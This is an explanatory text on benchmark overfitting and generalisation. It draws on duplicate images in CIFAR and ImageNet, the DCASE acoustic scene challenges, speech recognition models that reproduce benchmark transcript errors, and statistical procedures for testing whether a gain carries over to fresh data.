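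Test images that duplicate training images explain little of the accuracy drop on CIFAR-10.1. Recht and colleagues, using a looser definition of duplicate, counted about 800 in the original test set, or 8%. If a network with 93% accuracy gets all of them right, its accuracy $a$ on the rest satisfies $0.92a + 0.08 = 0.93$, so $a$ is 92.4%. Duplicates would then account for 0.6 points of the roughly 8-point drop.

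The problem is smaller still on ImageNet. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports that 269 validation images, about 0.5%, have near-duplicates in the training set, and that removing them barely changed accuracy. *Training on test data* (2019) describes removing 6% of the test images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, because they were near-copies. The accuracy of two simple classifiers then fell by 0.9 and 0.5 points.

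Duplication between training and test images can be much worse in newer datasets. *Scoring, Not Learning* (2026) reports that in a collection of product photographs from shopping sites, a random split by filename left 60.5% of test images with a pixel-identical copy in the training set. Grouping near-identical photographs before splitting reduced the share of test images with a near-copy in the training set to at most 0.9%.

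Removing duplicates can also affect the score by changing the class mix and shrinking the training set. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) studies malicious programs converted into images. Some malware families have more duplicates than others, so removing them changes the class mix. To test whether the smaller training set lowered accuracy, the researchers trained on data with and without repeated images and used the same clean test set for both. Including the repeats didn't restore accuracy, so they attribute the drop to the loss of test images that had a copy in training, not to the smaller training set.

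When a model is trained on images from across the web, its training data may overlap with many test sets at once. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) collects the overlap rates that model developers have reported. They range from under 1% for a set of Instagram images to as much as 21.5% on some test sets for CLIP, a model trained on web images and their captions. The developers often concluded that the overlap hardly affected their results, but the paper calls for independent checks.

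The same risk applies to rebuilt test sets. The photographs in ImageNetV2 have been on Flickr since about 2012 to 2014, and the labelled set has been public since 2019. For a model trained on web images collected later, ImageNetV2 counts as held out only if someone has checked that its images are not in the training data and that the developers did not use its scores to choose the model.

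## Audio recorded again under matching conditions

Recht and colleagues had to imitate a procedure that others had followed years earlier. In audio, the makers of a benchmark have sometimes recorded more data themselves with the same equipment. The organisers of DCASE (Detection and Classification of Acoustic Scenes and Events), a yearly research challenge, did this in 2017. The average entry lost more accuracy on the new recordings than any of the 101 image models had lost on new images.

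### The 2017 scene recordings

As in the later student competition at Tampere, entrants built classifiers that sort ten-second clips by the kind of place where they were recorded. *DCASE 2017 Challenge Setup*, by the organisers Mesaros, Heittola and colleagues (2017), describes a development set with 312 labelled clips for each of 15 classes. The evaluation set had 108 clips per class, so class mix cannot explain any change in score. The organisers withheld the evaluation labels during the contest.

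Entrants measured their accuracy on the development set by cross-validation over four parts, or folds. They could repeat this as often as they liked, so the development set worked as a public test set. The evaluation set was held out.

All the recordings come from Finland, and DCASE's task page lists the same models of in-ear microphone and recorder for both sets. The evaluation recordings were made about a year after the others. *Acoustic Scene Classification: An Overview of DCASE 2017 Challenge Entries* (Mesaros, Heittola and Virtanen, 2018), the organisers' analysis of the results, says the evaluation recordings come from similar places to the others, and in some cases the same ones, but according to the task page the places were all different.

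The accuracy of the organisers' baseline, a small neural network, fell from 73.8% on the development set to 61.0% on the evaluation set. (Their tables give the development figure as 74.8%, which is also the average of their 15 published class accuracies.) According to the overview, most of the 97 submitted systems fell by 10 to 20 points, and the winner fell by only 4.

*A Simple Fusion of Deep and Shallow Learning for Acoustic Scene Classification* (Fonseca, Gong and Serra, 2018) gives the average fall as 20.1 points, which is compatible with the organisers' description. Of the 92 entries with a development score in DCASE's published results, 53 fell by 10 to 20 points, 38 fell by more, and only the winner fell by less.

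| System | Development (%) | Evaluation (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mun (winner) | 87.1 | 83.3 | 3.8 |
| Han, best entry (second place) | 91.9 | 80.4 | 11.5 |
| Baseline | 74.8 | 61.0 | 13.8 |
| Li, entry 2 | 83.9 | 63.6 | 20.3 |
| Li, entry 1 | 91.0 | 53.7 | 37.3 |
| Vafeiadis, entry 1 | 80.4 | 61.0 | 19.4 |
| Vafeiadis, entry 2 | 95.9 | 49.5 | 46.4 |

Thirty entries scored higher than the eventual winner on the development set. Fifteen scored 90% or more on that set, at least 15 points above the baseline, but six of those fifteen scored below the baseline on the evaluation set.

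### Overfitting or different recordings

The organisers think a mismatch in recording conditions probably caused the fall, but they add that it shows how easily neural networks overfit. They mean that the networks fitted the development recordings too closely, which is not the same as adaptive overfitting.

To decide whether the gap came from the data or from a failure to generalise, they calculated the correlation between development and evaluation scores. It was 0.42 over all systems and 0.69 over each team's best system. They conclude that the systems were fairly consistent, so the gap came from the data.

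The correlations can't support that conclusion, because a correlation doesn't measure how far scores fell. If every system had lost exactly 20 points, the correlation would be 1, whether the cause was new recording conditions or overfitting that inflated every development score equally. A correlation well below 1 shows that systems lost different amounts, but either cause could explain this too. Some networks may have overfitted more than others, or some may have relied more on whatever had changed in the recording conditions.

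The correlations do say something about whether leads survived. A correlation of 0.42 means that development scores account for only 18% of the variance in evaluation scores. The published scores have a standard deviation of 4.8 points on the development set and 6.7 on the evaluation set, so the fitted line has a slope of

$$0.42 \times \frac{6.7}{4.8} \approx 0.6.$$

A system that led by 10 points on the development set led by about 6 on the evaluation set, on average. For the image benchmarks, a 10-point lead on the original test sets corresponded to average leads of about 17 and 11 points on the rebuilt ones.

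The figure of 0.69 overstates what a developer could have predicted. The list of each team's best system keeps the entry with the highest evaluation score, a selection nobody could have made before the results came out. It therefore drops the variants that generalised badly. For example, it includes the Li team's second entry but not its first.

Comparing entries from the same team is closer to what developers do when they tune, since a team's entries are often variants of one method. In 43 of the 80 same-team pairs with different scores on both sets (54%), the entry that led on the development set also led on the evaluation set, which is barely better than chance. Pairs at least 3 points apart on the development set did no better, with 13 of 24 keeping their order. These percentages are rough because the pairs come from a limited number of teams and many share an entry. Still, order changed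 far less often on CIFAR-10, in only 6 of the 502 pairs that were more than 0.4 points apart.

Some of the largest falls may simply have come from entrants testing on pieces of their training recordings. Entrants reported their own development scores, and DCASE warned those who made their own folds to keep all clips from one place together. An entrant who ignored the warning would have had a very high development score and a much lower score on the evaluation set.

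### The same network on two test sets

The previous year's challenge is a better test of the two readings than the correlations. The organisers had recorded the 2016 development and test data in the same campaign. For 2017 they cut all these recordings into shorter clips, used the clips as the new development set, and recorded a new evaluation set.

In *Deep Within-Class Covariance Analysis for Robust Audio Representation Learning*, Eghbal-zadeh, Dorfer and Widmer (2017) trained the same type of network for both years. They also tried adding a layer that rescales the network's internal representation so that clips of the same class lie closer together. The fold scores below are averages over the four folds.

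| Test recordings | Clip length | Plain network (%) | With the added layer (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 folds | 30 s | 73.9 | 82.6 | +8.7 |
| 2016 test set, same campaign | 30 s | 84.4 | 83.6 | −0.8 |
| 2017 folds | 10 s | 78.5 | 83.0 | +4.5 |
| 2017 test set, a year later | 10 s | 63.0 | 66.2 | +3.3 |

The plain network did better on the 2016 test set than on the folds, but much worse on the 2017 test set. Other entrants saw the same rise in 2016. *A convolutional neural network approach for acoustic scene classification* reports 79.0% on the 2016 development data and 86.2% on the 2016 evaluation data.

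Shorter clips explain little of the 2017 drop in accuracy. The first of the four 2017 folds uses the same training and test recordings as the 2016 contest. On those test recordings, the plain network got 84.4% with 30-second clips and 82.0% with ten-second clips. On ten-second clips from the new recording campaign it got 63.0%, even though that score comes from averaging four networks, which usually raises accuracy.

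The networks' scores on the 2016 test set count against the simplest overfitting explanation. Those clips also came from places outside the training data, so a network that had only memorised its training recordings would have failed on them too. Repeated tuning is also unlikely to have caused a 19-point fall, because honest tuning inflated scores by only a point or two on small test sets in the experiments described earlier. The best explanation combines the organisers' two readings: the networks had learned features that held throughout the first campaign, including at new places, but no longer held a year later.

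The table also shows that scores can fall without a gain being lost, and a gain can be lost without scores falling. In 2016 accuracy rose on the held-out set but a gain of 8.7 points vanished, whereas in 2017 accuracy fell by more than 15 points and most of the gain survived. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues suggest that the 2016 test clips were unusually close to the training data, so the added layer had nothing to correct. The 2016 test set has only 390 clips, so the deficit of 0.8 points is a difference of three clips. Sampling error of a few clips is still too small to hide a true gain of 8.7 points.

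In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues trained a gradient boosting machine, a classifier that combines many small decision trees, on standard audio measurements. It beat the baseline by 6.6 points on the development set (81.4% against 74.8%) but by only 0.9 on the evaluation set (61.9% against 61.0%). They had used cross-validation to choose the best of 81 combinations of settings. By the best-of-$k$ formula, this choice would inflate the development score by about 0.6 points if any two combinations disagreed on 6% of the clips, or by somewhat more because clips from the same recording are not independent. Selection therefore explains only a small part of the 5.7-point drop in the gain.

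When they combined this classifier with a neural network, the lead over the baseline grew from 8.5 points on the development set to 11.8 on the evaluation set. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they also compared network designs on the evaluation set after the contest ended, so that set was no longer held out for the combined system.

### What can differ between recordings that share a protocol

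The baseline's accuracy fell overall, with drops in ten classes and gains in five. It fell from 70.2% to 32.4% for parks, from 75.3% to 40.7% for beaches and from 97.1% to 64.8% for cars. It rose from 58.0% to 72.2% for trains and from 64.1% to 77.8% for residential areas.

A class's score can rise even if its new recordings are no easier. In Fonseca and colleagues' combined system, the worst confusion was labelling beaches and parks as residential areas. If new conditions make a classifier choose "residential area" more often, its recall on real residential areas goes up while its recall on parks and beaches goes down.

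The microphone and recorder were the same models throughout, so the change must lie mostly in the sounds recorded. Season is an obvious candidate, since a Finnish lakeside sounds different with bathers than with ice. Scenes of the same type can also differ, because two buses may have different engines or two libraries different ventilation. *A Multi-Device Dataset for Urban Acoustic Scene Classification* (Mesaros, Heittola and Virtanen, 2018), a paper on the 2018 challenge, mentions weather and the people at the scene as things the person recording can't control. The paper attributes the 2017 drop to the time gap. This explanation can't be tested with the 2017 data alone, because the date and most of the places changed together.

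The choice of places could also have been unlucky. The evaluation set has 18 minutes of audio per class, and each recording lasted three to five minutes, so each class has only about four to six recordings. One unusual beach can move the score for beaches by 20 points. DCASE calculated its 95% interval for the baseline, 58.7% to 63.4%, as if all 1,620 clips were independent, so the interval doesn't account for the small number of recordings.

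The strictest correction counts each recording as a single example. If recordings last four minutes on average, the evaluation set has about 68 examples and the development set 195, and the difference between the baseline's two scores has a standard error of 6.7 points. The baseline's drop of 13.8 points is 2.1 standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop, but it can't be ruled out. The other systems' drops add less evidence than their number suggests, because all the systems were tested on the same few recordings.

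### Later editions: new cities and new devices

For 2018 the organisers recorded ten kinds of scene in six European cities, all in February and March. They carried four devices at once: the binaural microphone (device A), two phones (B and C) and a GoPro camera (D). The evaluation clips came from new places in the same cities.

This time the baseline's score did not fall. It was 59.7% on the development set and 61.0% on the evaluation set when both contained only recordings from device A. Changing the device hurt the score much more. Mesaros and colleagues trained a version of the baseline on device A alone and tested it on all four devices.

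| Recording device | Development (%) | Evaluation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A, used for training | 58.9 | 63.6 |
| B and C, average | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| D | not included | 27.5 |

Most of the evaluation clips from A, B and C are simultaneous recordings of the same scenes, so the 16-point difference between A and the phones is almost entirely due to the device. Device D compresses its audio, which the organisers think may be why the network did so badly on its clips. The network never recognised a pedestrian street in them.

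The 2018 result shows that new places don't necessarily lower a score if the recordings come from the same cities and the same weeks. This fits the idea that the time gap caused the drop in 2017, but doesn't prove it, because the classes, the cities and the baseline network had also changed.

Later editions separated the effects of city and device more explicitly. In 2022 the training data covered ten cities and the evaluation data twelve. The evaluation data also included devices missing from training, some of them simulated by filtering audio from device A. *Low-Complexity Acoustic Scene Classification in DCASE 2022 Challenge* (Martín-Morató, Paissan and colleagues, 2022) reports that accuracy over all submissions was generally about 10 points lower on unseen devices than on familiar ones, but almost the same in unseen cities as in familiar ones. This doesn't rule out place as a cause in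 2017, because training data from ten cities is much more varied than data from Finland alone.

By 2024 the development data had a similar separation. Entrants trained on six devices and tested on a development split that added three more. The organisers then scored them on an evaluation set with five further unseen devices and two unseen cities. *Data-Efficient Low-Complexity Acoustic Scene Classification in the DCASE 2024 Challenge* (Schmid, Primus and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two scores agreed well for most teams. One likely reason is that the public split already tested models on unfamiliar devices, so entrants would have noticed early if a model relied on the sound of one microphone. The top ten teams also all used a training method designed to make networks less sensitive to the device.

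*Robust, General, and Low Complexity Acoustic Scene Classification Systems* (2022) describes how the development sets of later years reused recordings from earlier ones. The 2019 set for a single device has 14,400 clips, and 60% of them are the 8,640 clips that made up the 2018 set. The 2020 set contains the 2018 and 2019 sets, and the organisers used it again for the 2021 and 2022 contests. If a method was designed on the 2018 data, its score on the 2019 or 2020 development set comes partly from the same recordings that guided its design. Repeating a gain across these years is therefore much weaker evidence than repeating it on three separate sets.

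### Speech models that reproduce a benchmark's mistakes

Scene classifiers lost accuracy because they relied on conditions the public clips shared. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) looked for a more specific dependence in 11 open speech recognition models. They tested whether a model behaves differently when the audio sounds like a well-known benchmark. These models transcribe speech rather than classify scenes, and the researchers work for Hume AI, which publishes a rival benchmark.

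Speech benchmarks usually report the *word error rate*, the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the number of words in a reference transcript. Lebryk and colleagues used two public benchmarks, VoxPopuli, which contains European Parliament speeches, and LibriSpeech, which contains audiobooks read by LibriVox volunteers. They designed three probes, each for a case where the sound alone isn't enough to determine the exact wording of the reference.

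- *Reference disagreement* uses mistakes in the official transcripts. A speaker may say "Thank you, Mr President" where the transcript has only "Mr President". The probe measures how often a model outputs the mistaken version. To find the mistakes, Lebryk and colleagues took the places where a panel of four models unanimously contradicted the reference, which gave 1,113 mistakes in 745 VoxPopuli clips. In a subset that people had also checked, 93% of the flagged mistakes appeared in the human corrections.
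- *Masked-number recovery* replaces a spoken number with silence and measures how often the model still outputs that number.
- *Orthographic switching* uses words with two accepted spellings. VoxPopuli always has "Mr" and LibriSpeech always has "Mister". The score is the lower of the two rates at which a model matches the local spelling, so a model that always writes "Mr" gets 0 and one that picks at random gets at most 0.5. A score clearly above 0.5 means that the model adapts its spelling to the recording.

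The six models with the lowest word error rates on VoxPopuli (5.4% to 5.8%) also reproduced the most mistakes (18% to 30%). Models with error rates of 6.5% or more reproduced at most 10%. Six of the 11 models scored significantly above 0.5 on "Mr" and "Mister". Eight scored above 0.5 on pairs such as "any one" and "anyone", although LibriSpeech contains both spellings.

A rough calculation suggests that reproduced mistakes matter for the ranking. About 3% of the reference words in VoxPopuli carry a flagged mistake. The six leaders reproduced 22% of these on average, compared with 5% for the other five models. If each reproduced mistake means one fewer word counted as an error, this lowers the leaders' word error rate by about half a point relative to the other models. The smallest difference between the two groups is 0.7 points.

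### Fresh recordings from the same sources

Lebryk and colleagues collected European Parliament recordings from June 2026, after every model's training cutoff, using the procedure that had produced VoxPopuli. They checked by hand that the new transcripts had VoxPopuli's characteristic mistakes, such as omitted courtesies. They also collected 2026 LibriVox recordings from 14 readers who had not published there before the cutoffs.

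| Model | Mistakes reproduced, VoxPopuli (%) | Mistakes reproduced, fresh Parliament recordings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere-Transcribe | 30.4 | 12.2 |
| Canary-Qwen | 23.3 | 15.0 |
| Higgs-Audio | 21.1 | 16.8 |
| Granite-Speech | 20.8 | 11.7 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 18.8 | 19.3 |
| Parakeet-TDT | 18.1 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-ASR | 9.2 | 9.1 |
| Moonshine-Streaming | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Voxtral-Mini | 3.5 | 12.8 |
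| Kimi-Audio | 2.8 | 14.4 |
| Whisper-Large | 2.5 | 7.1 |

Five of the six leaders reproduced fewer mistakes on the new recordings, and Cohere-Transcribe's rate fell by more than half. Four of the other five models reproduced more. The average difference between the two groups shrank from 17 points to 4. The two columns involve different sentences and mistakes, so a change in one model's rate is hard to interpret alone, but each column compares all the models on the same source.

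The result was weaker for silenced numbers. The top models recovered about 40% of them on LibriSpeech, and several did only slightly worse on the fresh recordings. Cohere-Transcribe recovered 18.5% on VoxPopuli and 7.4% on the fresh Parliament recordings, but Canary-Qwen and Granite-Speech recovered slightly more on the fresh recordings than on VoxPopuli.

To hold the wording fixed, Lebryk and colleagues used synthetic voices to read the same sentences. They measured what they call *audio lift*, which compares how probable the hidden number is given the rest of the clip with how probable it is given complete silence:

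$$\lambda = \frac{\ln p(\text{number} \mid \text{clip with the number silenced}) - \ln p(\text{number} \mid \text{silence})}{\text{characters in the number}}.$$

For Cohere-Transcribe, the average was 1.52 on the real recordings, 0.92 when an imitation of a fresh Parliament speaker read the sentence, and 0.54 with a generic voice. At these values, the surrounding audio made the right answer for a five-character number about 2,000, 100 and 15 times as probable, respectively. Canary-Qwen also showed a clear drop from real recordings to imitated fresh speakers, and Phi-4-Multimodal showed a smaller one. Whisper-Large showed no such drop, so the synthetic speech is probably not the cause.

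The most direct evidence comes from joining clips. When Lebryk and colleagues added eight seconds of ordinary conversation to the end of a VoxPopuli clip, Cohere-Transcribe's rate of reproduced mistakes fell from 30% to 6% and Canary-Qwen's from 23% to 5%. Adding a different VoxPopuli clip instead left the rates unchanged. In five models, adding a VoxPopuli clip to the end of imitations of new speakers raised the rate by 4 to 10 percentage points compared with adding a control clip of the same length. Granite-Speech's rate hardly changed in either test.

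In three of the six leading models, removing one direction from the internal activations of a single layer cut the number of reproduced transcript mistakes by 82% to 92%. On clips with known mistakes in the official transcripts, the word error rate then rose when measured against those transcripts and fell by 25% to 40% when measured against the corrected ones. At least on these clips, part of the leaders' advantage came from reproducing the official transcripts' mistakes.

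Familiar voices don't explain why the leading models reproduce mistakes in the test data. In the version of VoxPopuli on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, 40% of the speakers in the test data also appear in the training data, but the models reproduced 22% of the mistakes in clips from those speakers and 26% in clips from the others. The models may instead be responding to something that the whole original collection shares and the fresh recordings lack, such as the sound of the microphones or of the chamber in those years.

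Lebryk and colleagues don't know how the behaviour arises in training, but they mention leaked test data, memorisation and selecting models by benchmark score as possible causes. The probes measure behaviour, not overall accuracy, so they don't show which of the 11 models would have the lowest word error rate on the fresh recordings.

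## How to check whether a gain generalises

Evaluators can check whether one model's gain over another on a public test set carries over by comparing both models on new examples collected the same way. If they see the new scores before settling on the models and the claim, those choices can depend on the scores, just as they could with the public test set.

### Fixing the models and the claim

The evaluator first freezes everything that can change either model's output or score: the trained parameters, preprocessing, decision threshold, any prompt and the scoring program. If the claim is about a training method rather than two particular models, the evaluator freezes the training recipe and decides how many times to run it.

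The next step is to write down the claimed gain, the score it refers to, the source of the new examples and the smallest gain worth having. For the animal classifiers, the claim might be that the new classifier is 1.5 points more accurate on photographs found with the same search words, and that a gain of less than 0.5 points would not justify replacing the old one.

*Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, fixes in advance which comparisons will count as tests. Its analysis program labels any comparison with fewer than 25 pairs of test items "insufficient sample", so nobody can decide after seeing a result whether the sample was large enough. Its designers also calculated beforehand how small an imbalance each comparison could detect. They raised one comparison from 30 pairs to 50 because 30 would have revealed only a very large imbalance.

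### How many examples the held-out set needs

A true gain has an 80% chance of being significant if it is about 2.8 standard errors, or $2.8\sqrt{d/n}$ for a discordant share $d$, so we can solve for $n$. *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator* gives a slightly more exact version, from a 1987 paper by Connor:

$$n = \frac{\left(z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{d} + z_{\beta}\sqrt{d-G^2}\right)^2}{G^2} \approx \frac{7.85\,d}{G^2}.$$

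Here $G$ is the true gain, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.960 for a two-sided 5% test, and $z_\beta$ is 0.842 for 80% power. To detect a gain of 0.5 points when 5% of the examples are discordant, we need $7.85 \times 0.05 / 0.005^2$, or about 15,700 independent examples.

| Discordant share | True gain 0.5 points | True gain 1 point | True gain 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6,300 | 1,570 | 390 |
| 5% | 15,700 | 3,920 | 980 |
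| 10% | 31,400 | 7,850 | 1,960 |
| 20% | 62,800 | 15,700 | 3,920 |

With only 2,000 photographs and 5% discordant items, a true gain of 0.5 points would be significant about 17% of the time.

The gain in the formula should be the smallest one worth having, not the one observed on the public test set. The animal classifiers had an observed gain of 1.5 points and 4.5% discordant items, which suggests that 1,570 new photographs are enough. But if the true gain is 0.4 points, as in the invented figures, the evaluator needs about 22,000.

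The discordant share $d$, the fraction of answers whose correctness changes, can matter more than the size of the gain. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) examines changes to systems that answer questions about long videos. One kind of change affected the correctness of only 2.5% to 7.5% of answers, so a 3.0-point gain from it was stronger evidence than a 3.5-point gain from another kind that affected many more. Evaluators can estimate $d$ from the public test set, but should allow for a larger value if the new examples may be harder.

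Standard power calculators can mislead here. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a common shortcut: multiplying a calculator's sample size for one of two independent groups by $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' results. The shortcut gives half the correct number of examples because the difference between two models contains the variance of both, and the shortcut counts only one. For models with 65% and 60% accuracy and a correlation of 0.3, the correct number is 1,028 examples.

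If the examples come in groups, the evaluator multiplies $n$ by the design effect. With ten clips per recording and a correlation of 0.3 between clips, the evaluator needs 58,000 clips from 5,800 recordings instead of 15,700 independent examples. Taking more clips from each recording helps very little, because even with unlimited clips per recording, the evaluator would still need about 4,700 recordings.

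A test set somewhat smaller than required loses only a modest amount of power. In simulations with grouped data, *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) found that a test set 20% smaller than required had 71% power instead of 80%.

### Scoring both models and resampling whole groups

The evaluator now scores both models once on the same held-out examples and saves the result for every example. A *paired bootstrap* turns these results into an interval for the gain:

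1. List the independent units, such as recordings, speakers or patients, with both models' results on all the examples in each.
2. Draw the same number of units at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Compute both models' scores on the drawn units and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences are the ends of the 95% interval.

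Scoring both models on the same bootstrap draw keeps the comparison paired. The bootstrap also works for scores that are not simple averages over examples, such as word error rate or mean average precision. *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022) describes the method for speech recognition. *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap* (2019) found in simulations that resampling whole blocks of utterances gave valid intervals, while resampling single utterances did worse when errors within a block were related.

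The right unit to resample depends on the claim. Baygin and colleagues advise deciding first what will be new when people use the model. If the patients will be new, the evaluator resamples patients. If the hospitals will be new, the evaluator needs several hospitals that contributed no training data, and resamples hospitals. With a handful of units, the bootstrap interval tends to be too narrow, and the only real remedy is to collect more.

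*DiarizationLM* (2024) resamples whole conversations in this way to compare systems that label who is speaking in a recording. Two larger models were not significantly better than a smaller one on any of three test sets. On one set of telephone calls, the smaller model's error rate was 0.60 points lower than the largest model's (p = 0.095), which doesn't establish that the smaller model is better or that the two are equally good.

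### Comparing the two gains

A held-out gain that is not significant doesn't show that the public gain has vanished. To find out how much was lost, the evaluator needs an interval for the difference between the two gains. The two sets contain different examples, so the variances add:

$$\mathrm{SE}(G_S - G_{S'}) = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}(G_S)^2 + \mathrm{SE}(G_{S'})^2}.$$

With a bootstrap, the evaluator resamples each set separately and subtracts the two gains in every round.

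The animal classifiers' gain on the public test set was 1.5 points, with a standard error of 0.47. Suppose 6.6% of the held-out photographs are discordant. The table shows four results the evaluator might get.

| Held-out photographs | Held-out gain (points) | 95% interval for the held-out gain | 95% interval for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | −0.1 | −1.2 to +1.0 | 0.1 to 3.1 |
| 2,000 | +0.8 | −0.3 to +1.9 | −0.8 to 2.2 |
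| 2,000 | +1.4 | +0.3 to +2.5 | −1.4 to 1.6 |
| 15,700 | +0.3 | −0.1 to +0.7 | 0.2 to 2.2 |

In the first row, the gain has shrunk, though perhaps only slightly. In the second, neither the held-out gain nor the loss is significant, so the gain may have carried over in full or disappeared. The larger set in the last row rules out a held-out gain of more than 0.7 points. It improves the estimate of the loss less, because the public test set alone contributes a standard error of 0.47 points.

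People usually check a gain because it looked good, so it will probably shrink somewhat on new data even if nothing else is wrong. Someone who only needs to choose a model for the new population can ignore this drop and look at the interval for the gain on the held-out data.

To claim that no worthwhile gain remains, the evaluator has to show that the true held-out gain lies within a small margin $m$ of zero. The usual *equivalence test* requires the whole 90% interval to fall between $-m$ and $+m$. If the true gain is zero, the number of examples needed for 80% power is

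$$n = \frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\,d}{m^2} \approx \frac{8.56\,d}{m^2},$$

or about 17,100 for a margin of 0.5 points and 5% discordant items. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which asks whether a compressed model is still as accurate as the original, gives this formula with 0.842 in place of 1.282. That value gives only 60% power, because the observed gain can miss the margin on either side of zero.

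### Looking for the cause of a loss

If the gain is smaller on the new data by more than sampling error can explain, the easiest check is to reweight both test sets to the same class mix and compare the gains again. If the gains now match, the difference in class mix caused the drop.

The next check is for test examples that also occur in the training data. For *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) took eight tables of data, added exact copies of 20% of the test examples to the training data, and compared the scores with those from clean training data. The copies raised AUC by 1.52 points on average, but by 2.55 for random forests, which combine many decision trees, and by only 0.65 for logistic regression, a simple linear method. A random forest would therefore gain 1.9 points relative to logistic regression without being any better on new data.

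Another mistake helped the simpler method more. In Sharma's experiment, using all the labels, including the test labels, to choose which columns of the table to keep raised logistic regression's score by about 2.5 points and random forests' by 0.74. Using the test examples to rescale columns or fill in missing values changed scores by about 0.1 points or less on average. The experiment covers small tables and three older types of model, so the figures themselves won't apply to large neural networks.

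To see whether overlap with the training data produced a gain, the evaluator removes the duplicated examples from the public test set and recomputes the gain. If the two sets share speakers or patients, the evaluator computes the gain separately for people who appear in the training data and people who don't. A lead only on the first group is little evidence that the new model will do better on new people.

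### Training a classifier to tell the two sets apart

Reweighting and duplicate searches only find differences that the evaluator thought to look for. A more general check is to train a classifier to predict which of the two sets an example came from. If both sets come from the same population, the classifier should do no better than chance on held-out examples.

In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) compared the training images with the official test split in a public collection of children's chest X-rays, in which models have to recognise pneumonia. They passed every image through a network trained on other pictures, then trained a logistic regression on its output to predict which split each image came from. They used five-fold cross-validation, so no classifier scored an image it had been trained on.

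| Comparison | AUC |
|---|---|
| Training images and official test split | 0.697 |
| The same, with the set labels shuffled | 0.503 |
| Normal X-rays only | 0.898 |
| Pneumonia X-rays only | 0.664 |
| Two parts of the training images, split by patient | 0.542 |

The classifier was clearly better than chance at telling the official test split from the training images. The result with shuffled labels confirms that the procedure doesn't find differences where none exist, and the last row shows how different two groups of patients from the same source can look. Comparing each diagnosis separately is also important because a change in class mix alone could make the sets distinguishable. Vangala and colleagues found no close copies of test images in the training data, but they could not identify the source of the difference because the collection doesn't record how its makers obtained the images.

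A second experiment shows how a random split can hide the problem. Vangala and colleagues trained a classifier on file properties alone, such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings. Within the training images it predicted the diagnosis with a balanced accuracy of 99.2%, but on the official test split it got 49.6%, no better than guessing. Pooling all the images and splitting them at random would put this shortcut on both sides of the split, so a gain that depends on it would appear to carry over. Vangala and colleagues don't show that any network trained on the X-rays themselves uses the shortcut, but Sculley and colleagues list file size and image shape among the clues that have leaked labels in real competitions.

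The classifier test doesn't reliably show whether a difference between the test sets matters. It may easily detect a difference that has no effect on the models or affects both equally, and it can barely detect one that lowers accuracy. For example, a network could barely distinguish CIFAR-10 from its rebuilt version, yet every model lost accuracy on the new images.

When the public and held-out sets differ but overlap, the evaluator can use the classifier to test whether the difference explains the lost gain. Each public example gets a weight proportional to $q/(1-q)$, where $q$ is the classifier's estimated probability that the example belongs to the held-out set. The weighted public set then resembles the held-out set in the features the classifier uses. If the weighted public gain matches the held-out gain, those features are a plausible explanation. A few examples with very large weights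 can make the result too noisy to use.

### Patterns of results and their likely causes

No single pattern proves a cause, but some combinations narrow the search considerably.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores fall, the gain stays about the same | The new examples are harder for both models | None needed for the gain |
| The gain shrinks, but the interval for the loss includes zero | Possibly only sampling error | Collect more held-out examples |
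| The gain on each class is the same in both sets, but the overall gain differs | Class mix | Reweight both sets to a common mix |
| The gain shrinks on a random half of the original data that nobody had used | Tuning on the public test set | Count the variants the developers tried |
| The gain shrinks within classes, and a classifier can tell the sets apart | Changed conditions that affect the models unequally | Vary one condition at a time, such as the recording device |
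| The public gain disappears after removing duplicates or familiar speakers | Memorised training examples | Retrain both models without the overlap |
| A few recordings supply most of the gain | Dependent examples | Resample whole recordings |

Several causes can act together. For instance, a developer who tunes a threshold to the class mix of the public test set will produce both the third pattern and the loss expected from tuning.

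### When nobody can collect new examples

For rare events, it may be impossible to collect a second test set. In that case, *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) gives an upper limit on adaptive overfitting using only the original test score and a description of the model.

"Rip van Winkle's Razor" defines a model's *description length* using an imaginary referee who fell asleep when the test set was created and knows only what people had discovered by then. The description length is the smallest number of bits of instructions that would enable this referee to train a model with the same performance. The instructions can be far shorter than a list of the model's parameters, because the referee has the training data and can find the parameters by training. They must work for most random starting values, so they can't rely on a lucky seed.

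The referee's ignorance is what makes the argument valid. At most $2^k$ models have a description of $k$ bits, and because the referee knows nothing that people learned from the test set, that list of models does not depend on it. The bound for models fixed in advance therefore applies, however many scores the developers saw. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model $f$ with a description of $|f|$ bits satisfies

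$$L_{\mathcal{D}}(f) \le L_S(f) + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln 2\; p\,(1-p)\,\big(|f| + \log_2(C/\delta)\big)}{n}}.$$

Here $C$ is the longest description allowed, and $p$ is the value of the right-hand side itself, which one finds by solving the equation.

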